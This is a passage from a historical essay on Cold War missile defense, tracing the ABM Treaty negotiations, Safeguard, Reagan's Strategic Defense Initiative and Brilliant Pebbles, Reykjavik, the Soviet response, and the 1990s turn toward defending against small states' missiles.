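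The 7,200 interceptors never appeared, and the Soviet Union completed only 64 launchers around Moscow. In a 1970 memorandum published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, CIA analysts judged that the Soviets had probably cut their plans because they realized that a determined attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors.

By then the United States was putting MIRVs into its silos. They were harder to ban than defenses because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside each missile. American negotiators asked for on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. In any case, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had already suggested in 1969 that a ban would leave the United States with fewer warheads for retaliation. The Soviet Union was reluctant to freeze an American lead in testing. Both countries kept adding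 MIRVs after the treaty had removed most of the defenses that MIRVs were supposed to defeat, because the extra warheads were also useful for destroying silos.

### Glassboro and San Francisco

In early 1967, Johnson held off deploying Nike-X and asked the Soviet Union for talks. Premier Alexei Kosygin gave a first reaction in London that February. The National Security Archive's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) records him dismissing the American argument about cost as "obscurantism and misanthropy" and a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way". But he also said that he understood how one side's defenses could stimulate the other to build new offensive weapons, and that he did not want to develop missile defenses because they were very costly. He objected to a ban on defenses alone because he expected the money saved to go into offense.

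Kosygin and Johnson met that June in Glassboro, New Jersey. Read's official summary, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, describes how McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons at lunch on June 23. Kosygin asked what mankind would gain if the two countries gave up defenses but kept developing the offensive weapons that made them necessary. Johnson assured him that the United States wanted to discuss both. Two days later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin again complained that the Americans seemed interested only in defenses. He saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

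Kosygin defended missile defense at the meeting, but his government had not settled its position. In August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, discussed the meeting with his American counterpart, Llewellyn Thompson. In a letter released by the National Security Archive (1967), Thompson reports that Dobrynin thought McNamara should have made his case against missile defense privately to Kosygin, because the large audience had inhibited him. The lunch had also ended before McNamara finished. Dobrynin indicated that the Soviet government had debated the issue at length, and that opponents of an agreement used technical arguments that diplomats could not answer.

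McNamara explained his position to the American public in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), given in San Francisco on September 18. He said the essence of deterrence was "assured destruction", his name for a second-strike capability. He estimated that 400 one-megaton weapons would kill more than a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. American alert forces alone had more than 2,200 weapons.

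McNamara expected a heavy American shield to provoke a Soviet buildup, which he called the "action-reaction phenomenon" in a speech. His own support for MIRVs was an example, since he had responded to a Soviet shield that was mostly hypothetical. Canada Declassified's *18 September 1967* recounts that he still announced in the same speech that the United States would build a light missile defense, directed at China.

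### From Chinese missiles to American silos

China had tested nuclear weapons but had no ICBMs. The Pentagon named the new system Sentinel and said it would defend against the Chinese force of the mid-1970s, "assuming they go ahead to deploy such a force" (LBJ Presidential Library, 2025). China did not deploy a missile that could reach the whole United States until the early 1980s.

Spartan might still be able to handle a small force of simple missiles. McNamara had estimated that 75 Chinese missiles would kill 10 million Americans without a defense and about one million with one, and that a light system would cost around $4 billion. The political pressure was strong, but he was not simply giving in to Congress, because he had recommended such a system in 1966. The plan also appealed to those more concerned about the Soviet Union. Walt Rostow, the president's adviser, noted in *Memorandum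 From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1967) that it would protect Minuteman silos to a significant degree. Burr (2000), in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*, adds that it gave the Joint Chiefs a system they might later expand.

Sentinel soon ran into opposition. The Army wanted sites near large cities, where it could add Sprints later, and many residents did not want nuclear interceptors in their suburbs. During a snowstorm, more than a thousand people came to a meeting near Boston to protest. Others objected to the expense. Hubert Humphrey (1969), who had just lost the presidential election to Richard Nixon, said the country needed the money to fight poverty and rebuild its decaying cities.

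Nixon stopped construction, reviewed the program and in March 1969 renamed it Safeguard. Its main purpose was now to protect Minuteman silos. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, said that even a thick defense of cities would leave 30 million to 40 million Americans dead, while a defense of silos did not have to be nearly perfect. Silos were also far from the suburbs. Nixon planned twelve sites, which together would still give some protection against a Chinese attack and accidental launches. That August the Senate split evenly on the first two, in North Dakota and Montana, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favor.

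Safeguard used equipment designed to defend cities, which was poorly suited to protecting missiles. A few large radars controlled all the interceptors, and an attacker could target the radars first. In January 1970 Nixon's science advisers reported that the system would only slightly increase the number of surviving missiles. A year later Kissinger's staff estimated that four sites would save about ten Minuteman missiles under the worst Soviet threat they could foresee for 1979. Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House in April 1970 that the radars could not distinguish warheads from balloons. Burr reports that Nixon attributed the warning to the company's scientists and its fear of bad publicity.

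The White House continued to ask for money, in part because it wanted something to trade with the Soviet Union.

### Bargaining over sites

The Soviet government announced in June 1968 that it was ready to talk, a few days after the Senate voted funds for Sentinel. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in Helsinki on November 17, 1969, as the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* (2019) recounts. Within two weeks the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, made an argument close to McNamara's, warning that even a thin area defense might look to the other side like the beginning of a system that would make a first strike easier.

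In 1970 the American delegation proposed that each side defend only its capital, which would let the Soviet Union keep its Moscow system. Kissinger apparently expected the Soviets to refuse, and a refusal might have helped him get more Safeguard sites from Congress. But the Soviet delegation liked the idea. The White House was then asking Congress for silo defenses it had just offered to give up, and Congress did not want to pay for a site in Washington. Kissinger later told Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, that he could not understand how he had accepted the proposal.

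American negotiators tried to recover by demanding four sites to defend missile silos, then three, then two, while the Soviets would keep their single site at Moscow. Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for the silo sites. Gerard Smith, the chief American delegate, wanted to ban all missile defenses and found some interest on the Soviet side, but Nixon told him in August 1971 to drop the idea. The two countries eventually agreed that each could have one site to defend its capital and one to defend a missile field.

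### The treaty's rules and how each side could check them

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972, together with a five-year freeze on the number of offensive missile launchers. Neither country would accept foreign inspectors on its bases. Article XII relied instead on "national technical means of verification", meaning satellites, radars and other equipment that each country operated outside the other's territory. It also forbade interfering with these means or deliberately hiding things from them. The negotiators therefore had to write rules about objects and activities visible from a distance.

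Article I banned defending the whole country against missiles or laying the groundwork for such a defense. That ban alone would have been hard to enforce, since a government could claim that its interceptors were for some local purpose, but the other articles set specific limits. Each side could have two sites, each within a 150-kilometer radius, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors ready at each. The two countries could locate and count each other's launchers by satellite. Spare missiles in a warehouse would escape this count, but the treaty also banned launchers that reload quickly, so spares would be of little use in an attack that might last half an hour.

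A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site per country, which made compliance even easier to check because a second site of any size would be a violation.

Article V banned developing, testing or deploying missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Mobile launchers would have been hard to count because they can move between satellite pictures, but under a complete ban, finding even one would show a violation. Each side could also watch the other's tests, which had to take place at agreed ranges. Neither side could see inside the other's laboratories, so the American negotiators treated research as permitted until it reached field testing.

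American officials disagreed about whether the agreement should limit future technology. The Joint Chiefs opposed limits on lasers and other new weapons, while Smith wanted the agreement to cover every conceivable system. Nixon told the delegation to seek a ban on deploying the new weapons but to allow research on fixed, land-based ones.

The treaty's most useful rules may have been its limits on radars. A nationwide defense needs large radars to track warheads and guide interceptors, and these take years to build and are easy to see from space. The treaty limited them at the permitted sites. New early-warning radars had to be on a country's borders and face outward, where they are exposed to attack and poorly placed to direct interceptors over the interior. An additional statement restricted other large phased-array radars, except those used to track objects in space or verify agreements.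 According to the State Department's analysis of the treaty, this would keep either side from preparing a nationwide defense by building radars supposedly meant for other purposes.

American analysts had concluded that the missiles at the Tallinn sites could defend large areas only if big radars elsewhere supplied them with tracking data. By limiting radars, the treaty therefore reduced the danger from antiaircraft missiles whose abilities nobody outside the Soviet Union could judge with confidence. It also banned giving such missiles the ability to stop long-range warheads or testing them for that role. This rule was among the hardest to check, because checking it depended on watching tests and interpreting them correctly. The radar rules worked better. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government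 admitted that it violated the treaty.

A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, met to discuss such complaints. The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave on six months' notice if it explained which "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". Nobody could verify that claim, but the notice still gave some protection because a country could not build a nationwide shield in six months. The United States used the clause in 2001.

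### Why did they agree?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in large part because the existing systems were expensive and worked poorly, but each side also wanted protection from the other's future systems. Both governments knew that Safeguard could not do its main job and that the Moscow system could not stop a large attack. They could have abandoned these systems without a treaty, as the United States had done with Zeus. The treaty also banned space-based systems that nobody had built, and there would have been little need for that ban if the only problem had been that existing interceptors did not work.

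The Soviet Union probably had more reason to worry. Its radars and interceptors were well behind the American ones, and Safeguard's first sites could be the start of a larger system. In July 1971 Semenov described the silo sites as the "nucleus" of an area defense, since they could protect targets deep inside the United States. The Soviet offer to talk came just after the vote on Sentinel, which suggests the same concern, although the two governments were also discussing other agreements that summer. Nixon and Kissinger therefore seem to have been right that Safeguard was useful as a bargaining chip, even though it was of very little use as a defense.

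Domestic opposition also led Nixon to give up a nationwide system, because it kept him from getting one. Without that opposition, he would have built twelve sites, or at least asked the Soviet Union to accept many more than two. By 1971 his staff thought it "highly unlikely" that Congress would ever pay for area defense, and they feared that it might cancel Safeguard altogether.

It is less clear whether the two governments shared a theory of stability. Kissinger told members of Congress in June 1972 that the treaty would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons. Three years earlier he had advised Nixon that a ban on defenses was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He doubted that a president would be as firm in a crisis if that retaliation could do more damage. Smith argued for a complete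 ban, but he too was thinking of American advantage, since one of his reasons was that American missiles would then be more certain to reach their targets.

The best evidence on the Soviet side comes from interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with former officers and officials as the Soviet Union was collapsing. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that by the late 1960s the Soviet leadership had accepted that nuclear forces were for deterrence. A 1968 Defense Ministry study concluded that the country could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. Brezhnev relied heavily on Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who opposed large investments in missile defense. During a 1972 exercise, briefers told Soviet leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million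 of their people. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button and wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise.

The same interviews show the limits of that acceptance. Nearly all the interviewees believed that the United States was preparing for a first strike. Military leaders looked for ways to strike first if they saw an attack coming, and later for ways to launch on warning. They wanted more ICBMs than the United States had. The interviewees were recalling events from about two decades earlier, and men who had lost the Cold War may have wanted to seem more peaceful or more threatened than they had been. Still, their accounts fit what the Soviet government did. It gave up on protecting the country from a large attack and kept its missile defenses around Moscow, while building many more missiles.

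Soviet planners thus seem to have accepted mutual vulnerability as a fact without considering it desirable. The same was true of Nixon and Kissinger. The two governments could still agree to the treaty because each cared more about being able to retaliate than about a shield it could not make work, and each could see whether the other was building one.

### The last months of Safeguard

Congress refused to fund a site in Washington, and the Soviet Union did not build one for its silos, so neither country gave up much in the 1974 cut to one site. The Army abandoned its Montana site with the main radar partly built and finished its North Dakota site, which reached full operation on October 1, 1975, with 100 interceptors. By then the House Appropriations Committee had voted to deactivate it.

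Congress had learned that the Army itself planned to take the site out of operation. President Gerald Ford's administration wanted to keep it but could not persuade Congress. According to Burr, this was the first time that Congress had ended a nuclear weapons program on its own. The Army shut the site down in February 1976, little more than four months after it became fully operational. The long-range radar stayed on, and the US Space Force still uses it to watch for missiles and track satellites.

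## What did the Strategic Defense Initiative try to do, and how did the Soviet Union respond?

On March 23, 1983, seven years after the Army shut down Safeguard, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He made the request late in a televised speech, 80 percent of which was about rearming against the Soviet Union, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004). The research program that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars.

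The Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended more emphasis on missile defense the month before. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004) attributes their advice to a fear that the Soviet Union would soon be able to cripple American retaliatory forces and still have enough warheads to destroy American cities. Reagan's own reasons were largely moral. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983), he accepted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but he called continued reliance on it "a sad commentary on the human condition" and asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" Donald Brennan had made much the same argument in the 1960s, but no president had based a program on it.

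Reagan warned that the work might last beyond the end of the century. He also conceded that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look like part of "an aggressive policy". He answered that the United States sought neither superiority nor advantage, but in the same speech he promised to maintain the nuclear deterrent and modernize the forces behind it. The United States would therefore have both offense and defense while it built the shield.

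Soviet leaders immediately accused Reagan of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about the interceptors around Moscow. According to a US estimate from the time, quoted in Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their defenses against a full American attack but would value them against a "degraded" retaliatory one.

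### From beam weapons to Brilliant Pebbles

Lasers and particle beams attracted the program's early supporters because the beams travel at or near the speed of light and could reach missiles during the short boost phase. But by 1984, when the Pentagon set up an organization to run SDI, its managers already recognized that beam weapons were immature and would cost too much for an early system. In 1987, an American Physical Society panel found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. Even in the best circumstances, it said, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research to judge whether such weapons would work and survive an attack.

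The managers turned instead to interceptors that destroy a missile by colliding with it. The Army had hit a target this way in June 1984, and the Air Force had already started a program to put such interceptors in orbit, called BAMBI, in 1961 (FPRI, 2026). In September 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger approved a first phase with interceptors in orbit and on the ground, along with satellites to track missiles and direct the battle.

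In this design, several hundred "garage" satellites would each carry about ten interceptors. By April 1988 the estimated cost of the first phase had risen from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion. A single Soviet antisatellite weapon could also destroy a garage and all its interceptors.

In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the United States could not assure the survival of its population if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. In a 1988 study, the office estimated that the first phase of the proposed missile defense system might destroy anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them. The office also saw a significant chance that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. Engineers could test it only against simulated Soviet attacks.

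Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed replacing the garages, satellites that would each hold several interceptors, with thousands of small interceptors orbiting separately. Each would have its own sensors and computer so that it could find and chase a missile without instructions. He called them Brilliant Pebbles. In a 1988 talk, he said that an effective one could weigh as little as 1.5 to 2.5 kilograms. He thought that mass production and commercial electronics might lower the price to $100,000 each, and that about 7,000 would be a reasonable number.

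The Heritage Foundation's *Brilliant Pebbles* presented the advocates' case that the Soviet Union could not destroy thousands of separate interceptors at once, and that each would cost several hundred thousand dollars, compared with $9 million for an interceptor in the older design. Official estimates of the savings were smaller. In 1989 the program and the Air Force put the whole first phase at $55 billion with Brilliant Pebbles and $69 billion without them. Ambassador Henry Cooper, who later ran SDI, recalled an estimate of $11 billion for 1,000 Pebbles, including launch, twenty years of operation and one replacement for each. That is $11 million for each place in the constellation, more than a hundred times Wood's target price for a single interceptor.

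Several groups of outside scientists and military advisers reviewed the idea in 1989. The JASON group, which advises the government on defense science, found no obvious technical obstacle that would stop the project. But it warned that commercial electronics might not withstand nuclear explosions in space and that Soviet countermeasures were a serious threat. The first flight test, in August 1990, was inconclusive because an explosive bolt fired too early and engineers lost the data signal 81 seconds into the flight.

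### A smaller shield

By then the Cold War was ending. In March 1990 Cooper recommended a defense against small attacks. He argued that unrest in the Soviet Union made an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely, and that more countries were acquiring missiles. President George H. W. Bush adopted this goal in his State of the Union speech in early 1991, according to a timeline by Wood (2005). The Department of Defense told Congress that the new plan, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS), would consist of regional defenses, ground-based interceptors for the American homeland, and interceptors in space.

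Under GPALS, the United States gave up Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. Some Democrats, including Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, supported the ground-based parts of GPALS but not Brilliant Pebbles, mainly because deploying weapons in space would violate the ABM Treaty. Baucom attributes the cancellation of Brilliant Pebbles to opposition in Congress and a lack of interest from the Clinton administration, which took office in 1993.

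The U.S. government had spent nearly $18 billion on SDI by April 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Brilliant Pebbles' a Last Hope?*. By the end of the century, the total for SDI and its successor programs was more than $60 billion, and the United States still had no working shield.

### Nitze's criteria

Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator who advised Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz, tried to reconcile SDI with arms control. In a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, he proposed deep cuts in nuclear weapons over ten years, followed by a gradual shift from offensive weapons to defenses and perhaps the elimination of nuclear weapons. Officials were unsure how these goals fit together. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech includes a private note by Kenneth Dam, Shultz's deputy, who wrote that SDI and deep reductions were both "articles of faith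 with the President". Soviet officials were saying they would have to add missiles if SDI went ahead.

Nitze's speech also set three conditions for deploying any defense. It had to be effective, able to survive an attack on itself, and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding more defense had to cost less than the additional offense needed to beat it. The last condition made a rule of McNamara's cost-exchange ratio. If a defense met it, the Soviet Union would waste money by building more missiles in response. Survivability mattered for crisis stability because an enemy would have a reason to attack early if it could easily destroy the defense.

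Some of SDI's strongest supporters thought the conditions were meant to sabotage the program. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, quotes the retired general Daniel Graham, who said that Nitze had put them in "to kill" it. William Burns, a general who had worked with Nitze, answered that they would kill only "an early, imprudent deployment".

The program never showed that any of its systems could meet these conditions. The garage satellites clearly failed the survivability test. Wood designed Brilliant Pebbles with Nitze's conditions in mind, and Cooper judged in 1990 that they promised to be both survivable and cost-effective. They may well have been harder to destroy than the garages, but they also had to be cheaper than the Soviet response. Wood himself thought that the worst case, in which the Soviet Union gathered its mobile launchers close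 together and fired everything at once, might require 100,000 interceptors. The Soviet Union could thus force the United States to buy about fourteen times as many interceptors by changing where and when it launched the same missiles. Gathering the launchers would make them easier to attack on the ground, but it would cost far less than 93,000 additional satellites.

### A new reading of the ABM Treaty

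The ABM Treaty allowed laboratory research on space-based defenses but banned developing and testing them, and SDI's engineers would eventually have to test their devices in space.

In 1985 Weinberger hired Philip Kunsberg, a former assistant district attorney from New York, to examine the ABM Treaty. Kunsberg pointed to a statement attached to the treaty about systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. He concluded that the treaty did not ban developing and testing these systems, even in space. On October 6 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, suggested on television that the administration would adopt this "broad interpretation".

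Nitze first opposed the broad interpretation but changed his mind after reading a classified history of the negotiations. He still thought that acting on the broad interpretation would upset allies and help Soviet propaganda. Reagan followed this advice on October 11, declaring that the broad interpretation was justified but that the United States would keep observing the traditional one.

The traditional reading seems closer to what the negotiators intended. Nixon's instructions had made an exception for research on fixed, land-based weapons, which would have had little purpose if development in space was also acceptable. The dispute was also about who decides what a treaty means. When Democrats won control of the Senate in 1986, Nunn argued that a president could not on his own reinterpret a treaty the Senate had approved.

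The dispute gave Soviet leaders a practical reason for concern. They could rely less on an American promise to obey the treaty once the American government had said that the treaty might permit the tests it was supposed to prevent.

### Reykjavik

In September 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to Reagan asking for "a quick one-on-one meeting". They met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on October 11 and 12. The Americans expected to prepare for a later summit in Washington. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev had planned a series of surprise concessions.

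On the first afternoon, Gorbachev proposed halving every type of long-range nuclear weapon, including the heavy SS-18 missiles that most worried the Pentagon. He gave Reagan a sheet of data on both arsenals. He also offered to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe without counting British and French weapons, which earlier Soviet leaders had insisted on including. Experts from both sides worked through the night and agreed on several details.

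The American record of the final session, the State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986), shows how close the two sides were by the following afternoon:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles | Eliminate all strategic offensive arms, including bombers |
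| Leaving the ABM Treaty | Not for ten years | Not for ten years |
| Work on defenses during that time | Whatever the treaty permits | Test space components only in laboratories |
| After ten years | Either side may deploy defenses | Negotiate what to do next |

Whether to include bombers mattered because the United States had the stronger bomber force. But when Gorbachev objected to leaving them out, Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

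They then returned to the word "laboratory". Gorbachev said he would sign at once if the Americans accepted it. Reagan refused. He had promised the American people he would not give up SDI, and he said researchers eventually have to test their work outdoors. He asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favor. Gorbachev answered that he could have understood a request to buy American grain, but that he would look like a fool in Moscow if he destroyed his missiles while the United States tested a shield in space. The meeting ended without an agreement.

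Reagan thought it absurd to lose so much over one word. He asked why anyone would object to a missile defense if both countries had destroyed their missiles. He wanted the shield as insurance in case someone cheated or a "madman" built nuclear weapons later.

His argument makes sense for the end of the ten years, but the Soviet Union faced greater danger during them. The deeper the cuts went, the fewer Soviet warheads a shield would have to stop after an American first strike. Gorbachev wanted to ensure that the United States would not be ready to deploy a shield just as his own arsenal reached its lowest point. Even with no missiles on either side, a shielded country could rebuild its arsenal with less to fear than an unshielded one.

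Reagan gave up very little by agreeing not to deploy a shield for ten years. Nitze saw no persuasive evidence that a worthwhile deployment could begin even by 1994. Limiting tests to the laboratory would have been a real sacrifice, because interceptors were by then the program's most advanced weapons and needed testing in space. But beam weapons needed years of laboratory work anyway, so Reagan might have lost only a few years of SDI by accepting this limit, in return for the largest nuclear reductions ever proposed.

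It is less certain that the reductions would have taken place. The two governments had not worked out how to verify that all nuclear weapons had been eliminated, and other nuclear countries were not part of the talks. The National Security Archive, in a statement reprinted by History News Network (2006), judged that the deal would have required "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side yet had.

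### The offer to share

Reagan offered to share the shield, in answer to the charge that it would give the United States an advantage. In a letter that July he had proposed a treaty under which any country that went ahead with defenses would share their benefits, provided both sides agreed to eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles. He repeated the offer in Reykjavik.

According to the record of the first afternoon, published by the Office of the Historian, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even sell his country oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or milk factories. He said that sharing America's most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said that he would give up the project if he thought that its benefits would not go to others. Gorbachev replied that he did not think the president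 knew what the project contained.

Reagan seems to have been sincere in offering to share the shield with the Soviet Union, but he would leave office in January 1989, before any shield could be ready. A later president could refuse to share it, and Congress or the Pentagon might try to stop one who agreed. They would have a serious reason, since a country that receives a working defense can study it and learn how to defeat it. Even if the United States kept its word, it would develop the shield first, and the Soviet Union would be exposed until it had one too.

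### Started, revived and relabeled

Gorbachev also told Reagan that SDI was not a military concern for the Soviet Union, which would respond in an "asymmetrical" way. This is hard to reconcile with his refusal to sign the next day. The explanation is partly political, because he had to persuade his own people and allies to accept cuts while the ABM Treaty was collapsing. The papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee until 1990, contain the rest of the explanation. Podvig used them to reconstruct how the Soviet Union responded to SDI.

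The Soviet Union did very little in response at first. The Soviet commission in charge of weapons programs met about twenty times in the third quarter of 1983, and none of the meetings concerned Reagan's plan. An official review led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, a forecast close to the American Physical Society's.

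The defense industry was more enthusiastic, because SDI gave it an argument for more money. In July 1985 the government approved two large packages of research, one for defenses on the ground (D-20) and one for space (SK-1000). It made no decision to deploy anything. The goal was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a shield of its own. On paper this looked like a Soviet SDI, but most of the projects were older than Reagan's speech:

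| | Project | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | Naryad-V | Attack satellites with interceptors launched on SS-19 missiles | New in 1985 |
| Started | Kamin | Place mines in orbit near satellites | New in 1985 |
| Revived | Skif | Attack satellites with a laser in orbit | Begun in 1976, then delayed for lack of a suitable laser |
| Revived | S-550 | Defend important sites at short range | Continued a design from the 1960s that had ended a few years earlier |
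| Relabeled | A-135 | Defend Moscow | Approved in 1978 |
| Relabeled | Energiya rocket, Buran shuttle, Mir space station | Launch and support spacecraft | Already under way |

The industry probably included its rockets and space station to protect their funding. Another project, an antisatellite missile carried by a MiG-31 fighter, responded to the United States but not to SDI. The Soviet government approved it two weeks after the second test of a similar American weapon.

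Skif was the most embarrassing project. In 1985 the industry rushed to prepare a large test spacecraft. It carried no weapon but had equipment for practicing tracking and targeting. By the time it was nearly ready, Gorbachev was demanding a ban on testing such systems in space. Officials canceled the targeting experiments in February 1987, and the Politburo, the country's top leadership, approved the launch only at the last moment. On May 15 the rocket worked, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Podvig suggests that the failure probably spared the Soviet Union a major diplomatic setback. All work on the next spacecraft had stopped by September.

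These events also help explain why Gorbachev fought so hard against a program that his experts doubted. He and his colleagues were not confident they could control their own weapons industry. As long as SDI continued, the industry could demand a Soviet version. An agreement restricting the American program would have restricted the Soviet one as well.

### Why Moscow stopped insisting on limits

Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the military and the defense industry for ways to defeat an American shield. The resulting programs, approved in the summer of 1987, relied mostly on proven technology. Engineers would shorten the boost phase, add heat-absorbing coatings, and make missiles spin so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. They would also add better decoys, as well as warheads that could maneuver or glide. One study proposed giving the SS-18 eight separate second stages,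 so that a space-based defense would face eight targets early in the flight instead of one.

Soviet estimates put the cost of the program for attacking American satellites at less than 1 percent of the cost of the SK-1000 package. Because both were Soviet research plans, the figure does not compare the cost of attacking a shield with the cost of building one, but it still shows why Soviet leaders found countermeasures more attractive than copying SDI. They implemented none of the countermeasures planned for their missiles at the time, reserving them in case the arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. Engineers could build them into the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s.

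In early 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would sign a treaty on medium-range missiles without limits on SDI. He and Reagan signed it in Washington that December, and the Soviet side also effectively stopped treating SDI as an obstacle to further cuts. Podvig credits the countermeasures with giving Soviet leaders the confidence to make these concessions. Gorbachev made the first one months before the countermeasure programs were approved, but some of the projects dated from 1984, and by January 1987 officials had already analyzed what the country would need if the United States left the ABM Treaty. Soviet leaders probably knew the main conclusions before they had a finished program.

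American politics also helped, because Democrats in Congress were defending the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty and efforts to reduce the budget deficit were limiting military spending. Gorbachev had failed to get Reagan to restrict SDI, but by 1987 he could reasonably expect Congress to restrict it somewhat. He also wanted the missile treaty because it would remove American missiles that could reach Soviet territory very quickly.

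### Did SDI win the Cold War?

Many of Reagan's admirers believe that SDI helped end the Cold War, or even the Soviet state, by forcing the Soviet Union into a technological race it could not afford. Some people who worked on the program make a milder claim. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt that the program had played some role in ending both.

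The evidence is strongest against the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union. The expensive projects in the Soviet packages were already under way, most of the others never got past the planning stage, and those that did were among the cheapest. Military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, but Podvig finds no sign that SDI increased it substantially. Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he relies mainly on what the country built and tested. His main source is one official's collection, which may miss what Gorbachev said in private, but a program expensive enough to ruin the economy would have left more hardware behind.

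SDI seems to have delayed arms cuts that the Soviet Union wanted anyway. This weakens one of the better arguments for the program, that it brought Soviet leaders to the negotiating table and made them offer more. They did insist on discussing space weapons when talks resumed in 1985, but Podvig finds that they had not yet made SDI part of their planning and had not changed their main positions since 1983. At Reykjavik in 1986, they offered enormous cuts in exchange for limits on SDI, which might suggest that the program was a powerful bargaining chip, but Reagan refused to trade it. The following year, the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate its medium-range missiles without getting any limits on SDI.

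Gorbachev was very worried about military spending, and fear of an expensive race in space may have strengthened his wish to escape the arms race. But in the internal discussions that Podvig studied, the cost of weapons did not become prominent until about 1988, after the important decisions about SDI.

The Pentagon had also hoped that a shield would persuade the Soviet Union to stop investing in large missiles. Instead, Soviet designers began developing new ways to get through it. They flew a gliding warhead twice in 1990, a year before the Soviet Union collapsed, and Russia later returned to the design.

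## Why did the United States leave the ABM Treaty in 2002, and what did it build?

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and by the end of the 1990s most politicians in Washington had settled on a new purpose for missile defense, which was to stop a small number of long-range missiles from North Korea, Iran or Iraq. American officials called these countries "rogue states". None of them had such a missile yet, and the first argument was about how soon one of them might.

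### A few missiles instead of thousands

In the mid-1990s, American intelligence agencies thought rogue states were unlikely to have ICBMs that could threaten the United States before 2010. Critics accused the agencies of shaping the estimate to suit the White House. A review led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, found faults in the estimate but upheld its conclusion, according to the Arms Control Association.

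Congress also created the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, a nine-member panel led by former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld. It reported in July 1998 that North Korea or Iran could do major damage to the United States within about five years of deciding to try, and Iraq within ten. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. The members reasoned that these countries did not need accurate, safe or numerous missiles, could get help from abroad, and were good at hiding their work. North Korea had deployed a missile with a range of 1,300 kilometers long before the American government noticed.

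On August 31, about six weeks after the report, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put a satellite into orbit, but American analysts had not expected the third stage. The launch made the commission look farsighted.

The agencies' estimate has held up better. North Korea first tested an ICBM in 2017, and Iraq never built one. As late as 2024, congressional auditors wrote that Iran's space program could lead to a long-range missile (GAO 2024). The commission counted its five years from a country's decision to build a missile, so they were not a forecast, though many people read them as one.

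Congress overwhelmingly passed the National Missile Defense Act of July 1999, which committed the country to deploy a defense against "limited" attack, whether accidental, unauthorized or deliberate, "as soon as is technologically possible".

Kile's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control* describes two reasons American officials gave for doubting that the threat of retaliation was enough to deter a small country with a few missiles. Some thought the leaders of these countries might not respond to such threats. Others, including Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz, worried that a country might attack a neighbor, believing its missiles would keep the United States from intervening. A shield would leave the United States freer to act, an argument Clinton's Pentagon had also made in 1999.

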